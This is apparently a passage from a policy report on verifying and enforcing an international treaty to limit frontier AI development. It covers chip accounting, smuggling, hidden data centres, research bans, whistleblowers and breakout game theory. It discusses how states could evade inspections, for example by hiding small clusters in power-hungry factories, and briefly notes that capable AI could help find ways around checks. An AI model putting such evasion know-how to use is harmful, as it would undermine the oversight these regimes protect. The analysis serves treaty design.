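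These protections would reduce the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which the inspections needed to prove compliance reveal too much. They may not persuade a government that expects the other side to find a way round them. Such a government might accept a power meter on the outside of a building long before it allowed a foreign device next to every chip.

### Old chips

Millions of chips already in use lack the security features a treaty might require. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee hardware in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Outside meters and limits on connections could cover older chips sooner. Baker and colleagues think precise measurements might need a meter for every chip, which would be a large undertaking. Using one meter per server would reduce the number at the 10,000-chip site to 1,250,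 but with a larger margin of error.

If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of old chips was doing, the owner could turn them off. It is much easier to confirm that a building is using almost no electricity than that its chips are training a permitted model. Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitoring at declared sites technically manageable largely because of this fallback. They did not assess the political or commercial consequences, which could be very serious if a government had to switch off a data centre worth billions because of an ambiguous reading. Inspectors would probably ask for an explanation and take more samples before a shutdown.

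### How much do six layers help?

If each of the six layers misses half of all violations and the layers fail independently, the chance that a violation escapes all of them is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If there is also a 20% chance that a single flaw defeats every layer at once, the chance of escape rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.016, or about 21%.

| Number of layers | No shared flaw | 10% chance of a shared flaw | 20% chance of a shared flaw |
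|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 21% | 30% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 11% | 21% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 11% | 21% |

A poor definition of "AI chip" might be such a flaw. If a new kind of chip fell outside the definition, its owner would not have to declare it, inspectors would not measure it, and staff who used it would have no violation to report. Once six layers are in place, looking for problems like this would help far more than adding a seventh. The figures are invented, and real layers can reinforce each other. For example, a state would need many helpers to tamper with thousands of meters, and any of them might reveal it.

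One way to find shared flaws is to pay skilled people to attack the system. Baker and colleagues suggest international competitions and tests by intelligence agencies. The 2026 power-meter experiments used disguises invented by researchers, mostly on single chips or simulated data. No government is publicly known to have tried to defeat a full set of layers at a working data centre.

### Can governments build it in time?

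The evaluation organisation METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimated that the longest time horizon among public models was about 27 hours, mainly on software tasks.

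If that rate continued for two years, the time Scher and Thiergart allowed for the guarantee hardware, time horizons would double six to seven times, making them about a hundred times longer. A model could then complete tasks that take a person well over a year of full-time work. Even during a six-month trial of power meters, time horizons would roughly triple. The trend may not last, and a longer time horizon does not in itself make a model dangerous. But governments that began building the hardware today could end up inspecting very different models from the ones they had in mind.

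More capable AI could speed up the work by checking chip designs and finding weaknesses before a treaty took effect. It could also help a state look for ways around the checks, and secret projects would need fewer people, leaving fewer potential informants. Funding has been scarce. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware guarantees in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider range of hardware. That money would buy a few hundred H100s at the price they quote.

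An agreement that had to start soon would therefore rely mainly on registers, visits, cameras and interviews. Governments could add power meters once the meters had worked at real data centres, and sealed cases once engineers had built them and tested them against attack. Until then, inspectors could say with some confidence how many chips a declared site had, but with much less confidence what the chips were doing.

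## How could secret projects and forbidden research be found?

A government breaking an AI treaty would probably do it away from the sites that inspectors visit. The other parties would have to find undeclared buildings, chips or people. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that this task is the most likely to become impossible as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Cameras and meters work as well at small sites as at large ones, but only if inspectors know where the sites are.

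A state can do part of the searching from outside, using its own satellites, intercepted messages and other methods known as national technical means. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates these from methods that need the suspected state's approval, such as inspections. Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow let each side use national technical means and forbade the other from interfering with them. An AI treaty could include the same rule.

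### Counting chips from the factory

Looking for missing chips may work better than looking for hidden buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer it because few companies make the chips and because several small data centres can do the work of one large one. Inspectors would count the chips the factories had made, subtract those at declared sites and those certified as destroyed, and try to find the rest. Sales records would show who first bought them. Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through ordinary channels at some point.

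Epoch AI has not identified which companies own 4.5 million of the chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work could identify the owners of many of them, but that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for. That is more than four times as many as xAI has in its first Colossus data centre in Memphis.

New chips are easier to track than old ones, since inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a declared site. The sooner inspectors started, the fewer old chips they would have to find. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months. If that continues, the total in existence will double at roughly the same rate, so a nine-month delay would about double the untracked computing power they had to find.

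### Smuggled chips

American export controls have already tested chip accounting, with poor results. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power, though the figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and press reports account for nearly 300,000. The rest depends on how much smuggling goes unnoticed, and Epoch AI guesses that 10% to 80% of smuggling comes to light.

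A newer estimate is higher. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, the research firm SemiAnalysis said in November 2026 that restricted Nvidia hardware needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China. That would be about 1.5 million B200 chips or 2.1 million older H200s. Chips smuggled in 2026 may explain part of the difference.

Even a chip company can struggle to find chips it has sold. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes an audit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. In late 2025, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them at other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had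 visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

Figures for data centre capacity and trade can expose false claims about where servers went. A Bangkok company reportedly received $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Epoch AI also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

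Treaty inspectors would have some advantages over Nvidia in finding smuggled chips. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that sellers often leave the checks to local salespeople, who want to make sales, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. Treaty inspectors could be people with no stake in the sale. China would also have promised to help, whereas today its law lets vendors resell smuggled chips. Owners might still hesitate to declare chips they had bought illegally, so governments would probably need to offer an amnesty. Scher and colleagues suggest paying owners to hand chips in.

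### Chips made in China

Sales records in Taiwan and the United States contain little information about chips that China makes itself. *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026), a Russian report on figures from the research company IDC, puts shipments of AI chips in China at 2.008 million in the first half of 2026, including 572,000 from Huawei and 678,000 from Nvidia. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the United States began allowing their sale in December 2025. If both figures are right, nearly all of Nvidia's shipments were other models or arrived by other routes.

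Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. It based this estimate largely on how much memory Huawei could obtain, some of it smuggled. If the estimate were 10% too low, chips equivalent to 88,000 H100s would be missing from the accounts. Those chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight hours.

Estimates of China's total computing power are just as imprecise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Inspectors could narrow this range by counting chips as they left Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would have to be so large and complex. But the Chinese government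 would have to let the inspectors in, and they would still have to find the chips made before they arrived.

### How large a site could a state hide?

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and its share of the rest of the server brings the total to about a kilowatt. A site with 100,000 of them draws around 100 megawatts, as much as 80,000 homes use. A site with 1,000 draws about one megawatt. The table assumes, as before, that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

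| H100 chips | Power | Time to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | Very large halls, heavy cooling and large power lines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Cooling towers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | Air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9½ months | Very little, since the site fits in a 12-metre container |

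The largest AI data centres are hard to hide because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that commercial images can show cooling fans, rows of backup generators and the transformers that bring in grid power. A similar building with lorries around its edges and none of this equipment is probably a warehouse. Satellite images can also show large power lines. An operator could bury them, but the digging would probably be visible.

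A site with 1,000 chips has few of these features. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an automated classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed every smaller one. Small data centres are also hard to pick out in electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, though the count probably misses some in China. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, but so do many ordinary businesses. The records also come from utilities, which in China are mostly state-owned.

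A state could hide chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues propose inspecting places such as aluminium smelters. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would struggle to hide 100,000 chips, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than the public research suggests.

Newer chips also need less electricity for the same work. The B200 uses up to 1,000 watts but does more than twice the work of an H100, so fewer than 500 B200s could replace 1,000 H100s.

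Satellites would be much better at detecting violations of a high limit on training compute than of a low one. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10,000 H100s more than nine months, long enough for someone to notice the site. A thousand hidden chips could break the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, so spies and informants would have to do most of the searching.

### Research that needs eight chips

Forbidden research can be even smaller. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study of the new algorithms behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers created about half of these algorithms with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

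However, an idea that works on eight chips may fail on 8,000, so researchers need to test ideas in larger experiments, which are easier to notice. A ban would also discourage most researchers, even if inspectors could not watch them all, because companies would stop paying for illegal work and few scientists would risk prison. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

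If progress slowed in proportion, then even at the higher figure, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by about 10% a year instead of by two-thirds. A ban could therefore be useful even if a few people got away with breaking it. But AI systems could make up for the missing scientists, and are easy to copy and harder to detect than people.

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban, in four groups:

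| Aim | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Find secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
| Watch declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, review before publication |
| Check how declared chips are used | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of requests to AI models |
| Stop dangerous knowledge from spreading | 3 | Better protection for algorithms and for models that can do AI research |

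He considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects. For declared organisations, he favours automated checks. Software would scan a company's code and the requests people send to its models, and alert a human only when something looks like forbidden research.

Scher also thinks highly of checking the training methods used at declared sites. A team that discovered a better method on a few hidden chips would probably want to try it on a large cluster. Inspectors at a declared cluster would review the training code and could ask where an unfamiliar method came from. This would not help if the team also had a large hidden cluster, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a research ban.

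### Whistleblowers, interviews and key staff

A large secret project needs engineers, electricians, cooling technicians and suppliers, and any of them might report it. Governments could offer anonymous channels and rewards, and extend the draft treaty's offer of asylum to informants' families. Scher models these rewards on an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI violation might not lead to a fine, so governments would need another source of money. Scher and colleagues warn that a government might see rewards as paying its citizens to betray it.

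Interviews could get information from people who would never come forward. Inspectors might ask researchers separately what they had worked on since the ban began and compare their answers with company records. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors. However, a researcher is unlikely to accuse their government while one of its officials is in the room.

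Lie detectors would add little. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 researchers work on a secret project, and that a test catches 80% of liars but wrongly flags 10% of honest people. It would flag 40 of the researchers on the project, along with 995 honest people. Scher would use such results only as a reason to investigate further, and notes that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening.

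Inspectors could also track where key people work. So few people can advance frontier AI that intelligence agencies could notice if dozens of leading specialists left their jobs and stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb programme.

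### Privacy and scientific freedom

Monitoring researchers closely enough to find forbidden work would be intrusive. Under some of Scher's proposals, researchers would have monitoring software on their work computers, leave their phones outside the laboratory and submit papers to officials before publication. To detect AI systems doing forbidden research, software would have to scan ordinary users' requests to chatbots. Scher warns that bad actors could use such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A Chinese official could, for example, cite the treaty to justify monitoring a scientist's foreign contacts.

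Officials who review research before publication would also make honest mistakes, because nobody can reliably predict where a piece of research will lead. A method that makes medical software cheaper to train might do the same for a frontier model. American courts might reject such reviews as a limit on free speech. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

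Some safeguards would reduce these drawbacks. Software could report only possible violations and keep everything else private, and an international judge could approve searches. Whistleblower programmes intrude the least, since they don't require anyone to monitor people who have done nothing wrong. A treaty could start with whistleblower programmes and add review of research only if there were evidence of cheating.

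### Do these methods work equally well in open and closed societies?

In China, which has no free press or independent courts, informing on a secret project would be especially dangerous. Spying can carry the death penalty, and in 2017 The New York Times reported that China had killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA informants between 2010 and 2012.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each employee of a secret project has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year in an open society and a 0.1% chance in a closed one. The chance that at least one does so is then:

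| People who know | Open society | Closed society |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 2,000 | Almost 100% | 86% |

These percentages are invented, and a government would choose people it trusted, so the real chances of a leak could be lower. On these assumptions, a closed state could keep a project secret with ten times as many people as an open one could. But in either country, a very large project would probably leak and a very small one might stay secret.

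Public records make data centers in the United States easier to find. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI combines land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of American sites. Chinese analysts can read the same records without spying.

Secrets leak from closed states too, through defectors and paperwork. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed his country's secret germ-weapons programme. More recently, C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit, used Chinese government records and trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips, though it found far fewer than estimates of the total imply. GZERO Media reports that purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes are on public record, including some from November 2026. Officials might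 hide such records if a treaty made the purchases a serious violation.

Satellites can monitor China without a free press or Beijing's consent. In 2021 researchers used commercial satellite images to find fields of new, unannounced missile silos in the Chinese desert. One field was near Hami, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* reports that the company that supplied the images says it photographs all the world's land every day. A large data centre would be about as easy to spot as the silos, but a thousand chips in an existing office block would be harder to find.

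China would have reasons to doubt that America's openness would expose cheating. During the Second World War the United States employed more than 100,000 people to build the atomic bomb without the public finding out, although Soviet spies did. The United States still runs classified programmes that journalists cannot visit. It also has far more AI chips than China, so 10,000 missing chips would be harder to notice in the United States.

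Satellites can find the largest data centres in either country, so the difference between the two societies matters most for research and for sites of around a thousand chips or fewer, where the evidence would have to come mainly from people. If an informant or a satellite image pointed to a suspicious building in China, foreign inspectors would still have to get inside. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member cannot refuse such a visit, but no member has ever demanded one.

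## What happens when a party breaks the agreement?

Governments have broken arms control treaties, sometimes for years before anyone could prove it. The consequences depended mostly on how strong the violator was and how clear the evidence was, and less on the text of the treaty.

### Five treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it, then built a secret network of laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government didn't believe them, but it had no right to inspect the site. Its formal remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme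 had existed.

Research on AI algorithms is also easy to hide, so a ban on it that relied on good faith would probably fail in the same way. A ban on large training runs would be easier to police.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspectors watched the gates of one missile factory in each country for thirteen years, until the inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, later said that the missile's range fell just short of 500 kilometres, and accused the United States of violations in return. Five years of talks did not resolve the dispute, and the treaty collapsed.

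An AI treaty could lead to the same kind of argument, with one side insisting that a training run had stayed just under 10²⁴ FLOP. AI is also harder to disarm than missiles, which cannot fly again once engineers have cut them up. A data centre that has stopped training a forbidden model could restart the same day.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons aren't building them. In the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in places the inspectors didn't see. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then gained wider powers to look for undeclared material. Iraq later obstructed separate UN inspections, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed it for four days.

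North Korea joined the same treaty in 1985. In 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, partly because of intelligence from other countries, and North Korea refused. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that not all other states have recognised the withdrawal. The lack of recognition has made little practical difference. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that UN sanctions did not stop the weapons programme.

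Undeclared AI chips would pose much the same problem as Iraq's undeclared laboratories. But Iraq and North Korea were far weaker than the states trying to restrain them, whereas the most likely violators of an AI treaty would include its two strongest members. Bombing either of them, as the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in 1998, would risk nuclear war.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The United States has repeatedly accused Russia and Iran of breaking the convention, yet it has never requested such an inspection. An accuser would have to reveal some of what it knew, might find nothing and could expect a challenge in return. Governments would probably have the same worries about requesting AI inspections. Inspectors who arrived late would also find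 less than they would in a chemical case, because an operator can erase a model in minutes, while some chemicals leave traces for weeks.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out gases that damage the ozone layer. It bans members from trading those gases with non-members, which gave countries a reason to join and stay in, and every UN member eventually joined. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell.

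Cutting off supplies could work for AI too, because a few companies make most AI chips, just as a few made most of the world's ozone-damaging gases. But frontier AI has no obvious substitute, while industry soon found affordable ones for the gases. Anyone with the right instruments could also detect the gases in the air, which isn't possible with secret AI training.

The Chinese case is still encouraging in one respect, because the producers seem to have been private firms and Beijing could therefore correct the breach without admitting that it had cheated. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues offers governments a similar option, since it requires a government that discovers a forbidden training run on its own territory to report and stop it.

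### When does cheating pay?

Suppose a government gains G by cheating if nobody notices, and loses L if someone does. If the chance of detection is p, its expected gain from cheating is (1 − p) × G − p × L, which is negative when p is greater than G/(G + L). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. Inspectors could therefore miss more than three-quarters of violations and still deter cheating, as long as the penalty was this heavy and the government believed the other parties would impose it.

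With a lighter penalty of 5, the inspectors would need a 67% chance of detection. A larger prize also raises the chance they need. If a government thought that secret progress would bring a decisive advantage worth 160, they would need an 80% chance even with a loss of 40. A treaty that easily deterred cheating at first could therefore stop deterring it as AI became more powerful.

The chance of detection would probably fall over the same period, because Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to become harder to find as algorithms improve. Governments would then need heavier penalties or better intelligence to keep deterrence at the same level.

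Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that have paused frontier AI development, one of them six months ahead. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and a race is worth 1. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if the other doesn't notice in time, and loses it 1.5 if the other finds out and resumes racing. A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating.

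But at that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing this to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for because it would cost more than the agreement was worth to them. The most monitoring both would pay for would detect cheating about 49% of the time. Such deterrence might satisfy two cautious governments, but it would be poor protection against a leader who liked taking risks or misjudged the odds.

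Aarne and Petrie calculate how confident a state would have to be of winning an AI race before it should break the agreement. They assume that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, that losing is worth nothing, and that racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A state should then cheat only if it has more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning were worth twice as much as the agreement, a 56% chance would be enough. Fast detection keeps the cheating state's chance of winning close to 50% because the other side can start racing almost as soon as it does.

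Aarne and Petrie assume that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, though they concede that most governments would disagree. A state that could accept coming second has less to fear from a race, so it would be more tempted to cheat than their figures imply.

### How long would the others have to respond?

Detecting a violation is useful only if it happens before the violator gets what it wants. Breakout time is how long that takes once a party starts cheating. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make a forbidden training run take over 100 times longer. Forcing a violator to use 10,000 hidden H100 chips instead of a million declared ones would slow the run by about that much. The table again assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

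| Size of training run | 10,000 hidden chips | One million declared chips, used openly |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 9½ months | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 29 days |

Breaking the agreement in secret would therefore take a state much longer than breaking it openly, though inspectors at its data centres would notice an open breach on the first day. These times cover only the final training run. The developers would also need to prepare the run and test the model, and the state would then need time to turn the model into a military or economic advantage.

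Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and the factories that make them, which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they think governments can track the chips, and because people would lose the use of safe AI. Under their treaty, either side could therefore break the agreement and quickly resume the AI development it restricts.

Gan finds that the time to respond to a violation can shrink even while both countries comply. During a pause, they stop advancing their models but keep installing chips, and in the main example computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore has more hardware and needs less time to catch up.

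| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement to each country after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The follower starts six months behind but needs a year to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and it has less to copy as the gap closes. As the months in the middle column fall, the countries need more monitoring to catch a cheat in time. A race is worth 1 to each country, and after about 19 months the agreement is worth less than that once the burden of monitoring is subtracted. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the agreement would reach that point after 11 months.

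If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would remain worthwhile for much longer, almost 32 months. Closer rivals would have less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the two could not sustain an agreement at the original monitoring cost. A joint limit on new chips should also extend the time, because growth in computing power shortens it.

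Gan's paper partly tests Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. This five-year pause is much longer than any of these periods, so the plan would need cheaper monitoring or a greater benefit from cooperation than Gan assumes in the example.

The months are illustrative, because they depend on invented values for winning, losing and monitoring. In Gan's simulation, a follower that overtakes a paused leader still loses the race to the most advanced AI, because the leader restarts on schedule and has more computing power. Cheating benefits the follower in the model only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it to attack or coerce the leader.

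### The response in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose that governments talk first, then inspect, then punish. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would make the main decisions.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The accused state acknowledges a complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within 5 days | Any party can complain |
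| Challenge inspection | Inspectors enter the suspected site within 24 hours of the decision | The Council, by consensus |
| Penalties | The violator accepts more monitoring or gives up chips, or the Council calls for sanctions | The Council, by consensus |
| Protective actions | A party sabotages, seizes or destroys the equipment | Any party with credible evidence; the Council reviews it afterwards |

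The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues chose five days because AI moves quickly, and they say even that may be too long. A state openly using a million chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP before its explanation was due.

The requirement for consensus is a bigger weakness. If the United States or China accused the other of a violation, the accused country could veto both the inspection and any finding against it. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects. An AI treaty could copy that rule, though the United States and China might refuse to sign if other countries could outvote them.

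The draft describes attacks as a last resort, after trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN. Those intermediate steps would work mainly against third countries, so in a dispute between the two main parties, the accuser might have no option between requesting an explanation and attacking. An attacker must state publicly what would make it stop, and the other parties promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression. Neither Beijing nor Washington seems likely to keep that promise if a missile hits one of its data centres.

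A party could also leave legally by giving 12 months' notice, during which it would have to remove its large AI clusters from its territory or make them permanently unusable. A great power leaving to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to give up its chips first. Finke recommends only four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. With a longer period, members could be stuck in the treaty while an outsider caught up. But a shorter period also makes it easier to leave and gives the other members less time to change the departing government's mind.

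Scher and colleagues mention some ways to rely less on promises. The United States and China could each install a switch in the other's data centres that could permanently shut them down, or keep important clusters in third countries that could confiscate them. Either would make breakout harder, but a state that feared an unprovoked shutdown might consider the switch more dangerous than the cheating it was meant to prevent.

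### Why the UN Security Council could not enforce it

Treaties often leave serious breaches to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The UN Charter makes a country abstain when the Council votes on the peaceful settlement of its own dispute, but not when it votes on enforcement, so China could veto sanctions against itself.

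The UN Security Council can act against weaker states when the permanent members agree. It imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after the country's 2006 nuclear test, with Chinese and Russian support. But in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. Permanent members also protect their allies. In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the UN-backed investigation into chemical attacks in Syria.

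Countries could impose sanctions without the Council. The United States and its allies could stop selling China chips and chip-making machines, and China could restrict exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need, as it did during its trade dispute with the United States in 2025. These measures would be painful, but a government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power might accept them. The United States has already restricted chip sales to China, so it would have less left to withhold.

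The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that China would accept any enforcement. It argues that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to stop others from making it comply. The United States has also weakened trade enforcement by blocking the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019. Both examples suggest that an AI treaty should not rely on a court that either government could disable.

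Finke thinks reputation would be the main thing holding great powers to an agreement. A state known to have cheated might find it harder to negotiate other treaties or to sell its AI abroad. This could matter to China, which wants other countries to adopt its models and standards. But reputation did not keep the Soviet Union from making biological weapons, perhaps because its leaders did not expect anyone to prove it.

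### The threat to resume racing

If the United States or China broke an agreement between them, the main sanction would be the end of the agreement itself. The other country could go back to building frontier AI as fast as possible. It would need no permission, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach of a two-country treaty by one country entitles the other to suspend it.

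The threat deters only if the injured country would carry it out. In Gan's main example it would, because racing is worth 1 and continuing to wait is worth 0.6. That example assumes a fairly low risk of catastrophe. Gan also tries the AI Futures Project's much more pessimistic scenario, in which racing from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower get ahead than race, and the follower would know it. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made racing safe enough, and about four months later monitoring becomes too expensive.

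In Aarne and Petrie's model, as in the stag hunt, greater danger makes an agreement more stable. But they assume that a country will always respond to the other's breach by racing to develop AI, whereas Gan asks whether it would want to. Gan's approach seems more realistic, because a government that signed a treaty out of fear of catastrophe would be reluctant to make catastrophe more likely by racing.

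The threat is also too severe for small breaches. No party would want to restart the race over 500 missing chips, so a party might test how much it could get away with. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, to stop a state from committing several ambiguous violations that together amount to a serious one. For example, a treaty could let the injured side carry out a training run as large as the violator's, under inspection, or reduce the violator's quota of new chips.

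An agreement could survive a breach if the violator had not gained much of a lead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the violator could win back some trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. But after finding one secret data centre, the other side would wonder how many more it had missed. If trust collapsed, both countries would still have huge numbers of chips, which they could use for forbidden work almost immediately. The resulting race could be faster and more dangerous than the one the agreement had stopped.

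### False alarms

An honest state could suffer the same punishment by mistake. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival is cheating, and a test catches 90% of cheats but also wrongly flags 5% of honest states. If the test flags the rival, the chance that it is cheating is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.049), or 27%, so acting on the first alarm would usually mean punishing an innocent state. A second, independent test with the same result raises the chance to 87%, and a third raises it to 99%.

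Further checks take time, which is why Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps that starts with cheap ones:

- The accuser asks for clarification.
- Inspectors examine the suspicious site or group of staff more closely, for instance by sampling more chips or interviewing more people.
- The accused state lets tests reveal more than a simple pass or fail. Its own employees could check the records first, and foreign inspectors could read the code if doubts remained.
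- In an emergency, the operator switches off some or all of its AI chips while the investigation continues.

Temporarily shutting down a declared site protects the accuser from a suspected violation there and doesn't require proof of guilt. At the rental price that Baker and colleagues use, $2 an hour for an H100, idling 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day. If the suspicion proved false, a government could compensate the owner for a week's shutdown. Shutting down every cluster in a country would be far more expensive, and hospitals and businesses would lose services they relied on. It also wouldn't stop chips at a secret site.

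Regular meetings can settle some doubts before they become accusations. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created a permanent commission to discuss compliance with their nuclear agreements in private. Soviet officials complained there about shelters that hid American missile silos from satellites, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. A similar commission for AI could include engineers who could explain why a data centre had used more power than expected.

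Visits can also help establish whether a party has broken the agreement. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, and promises of food aid, American inspectors went in and found empty tunnels. An empty building would be less conclusive for AI, because the owner could have moved the chips the week before.

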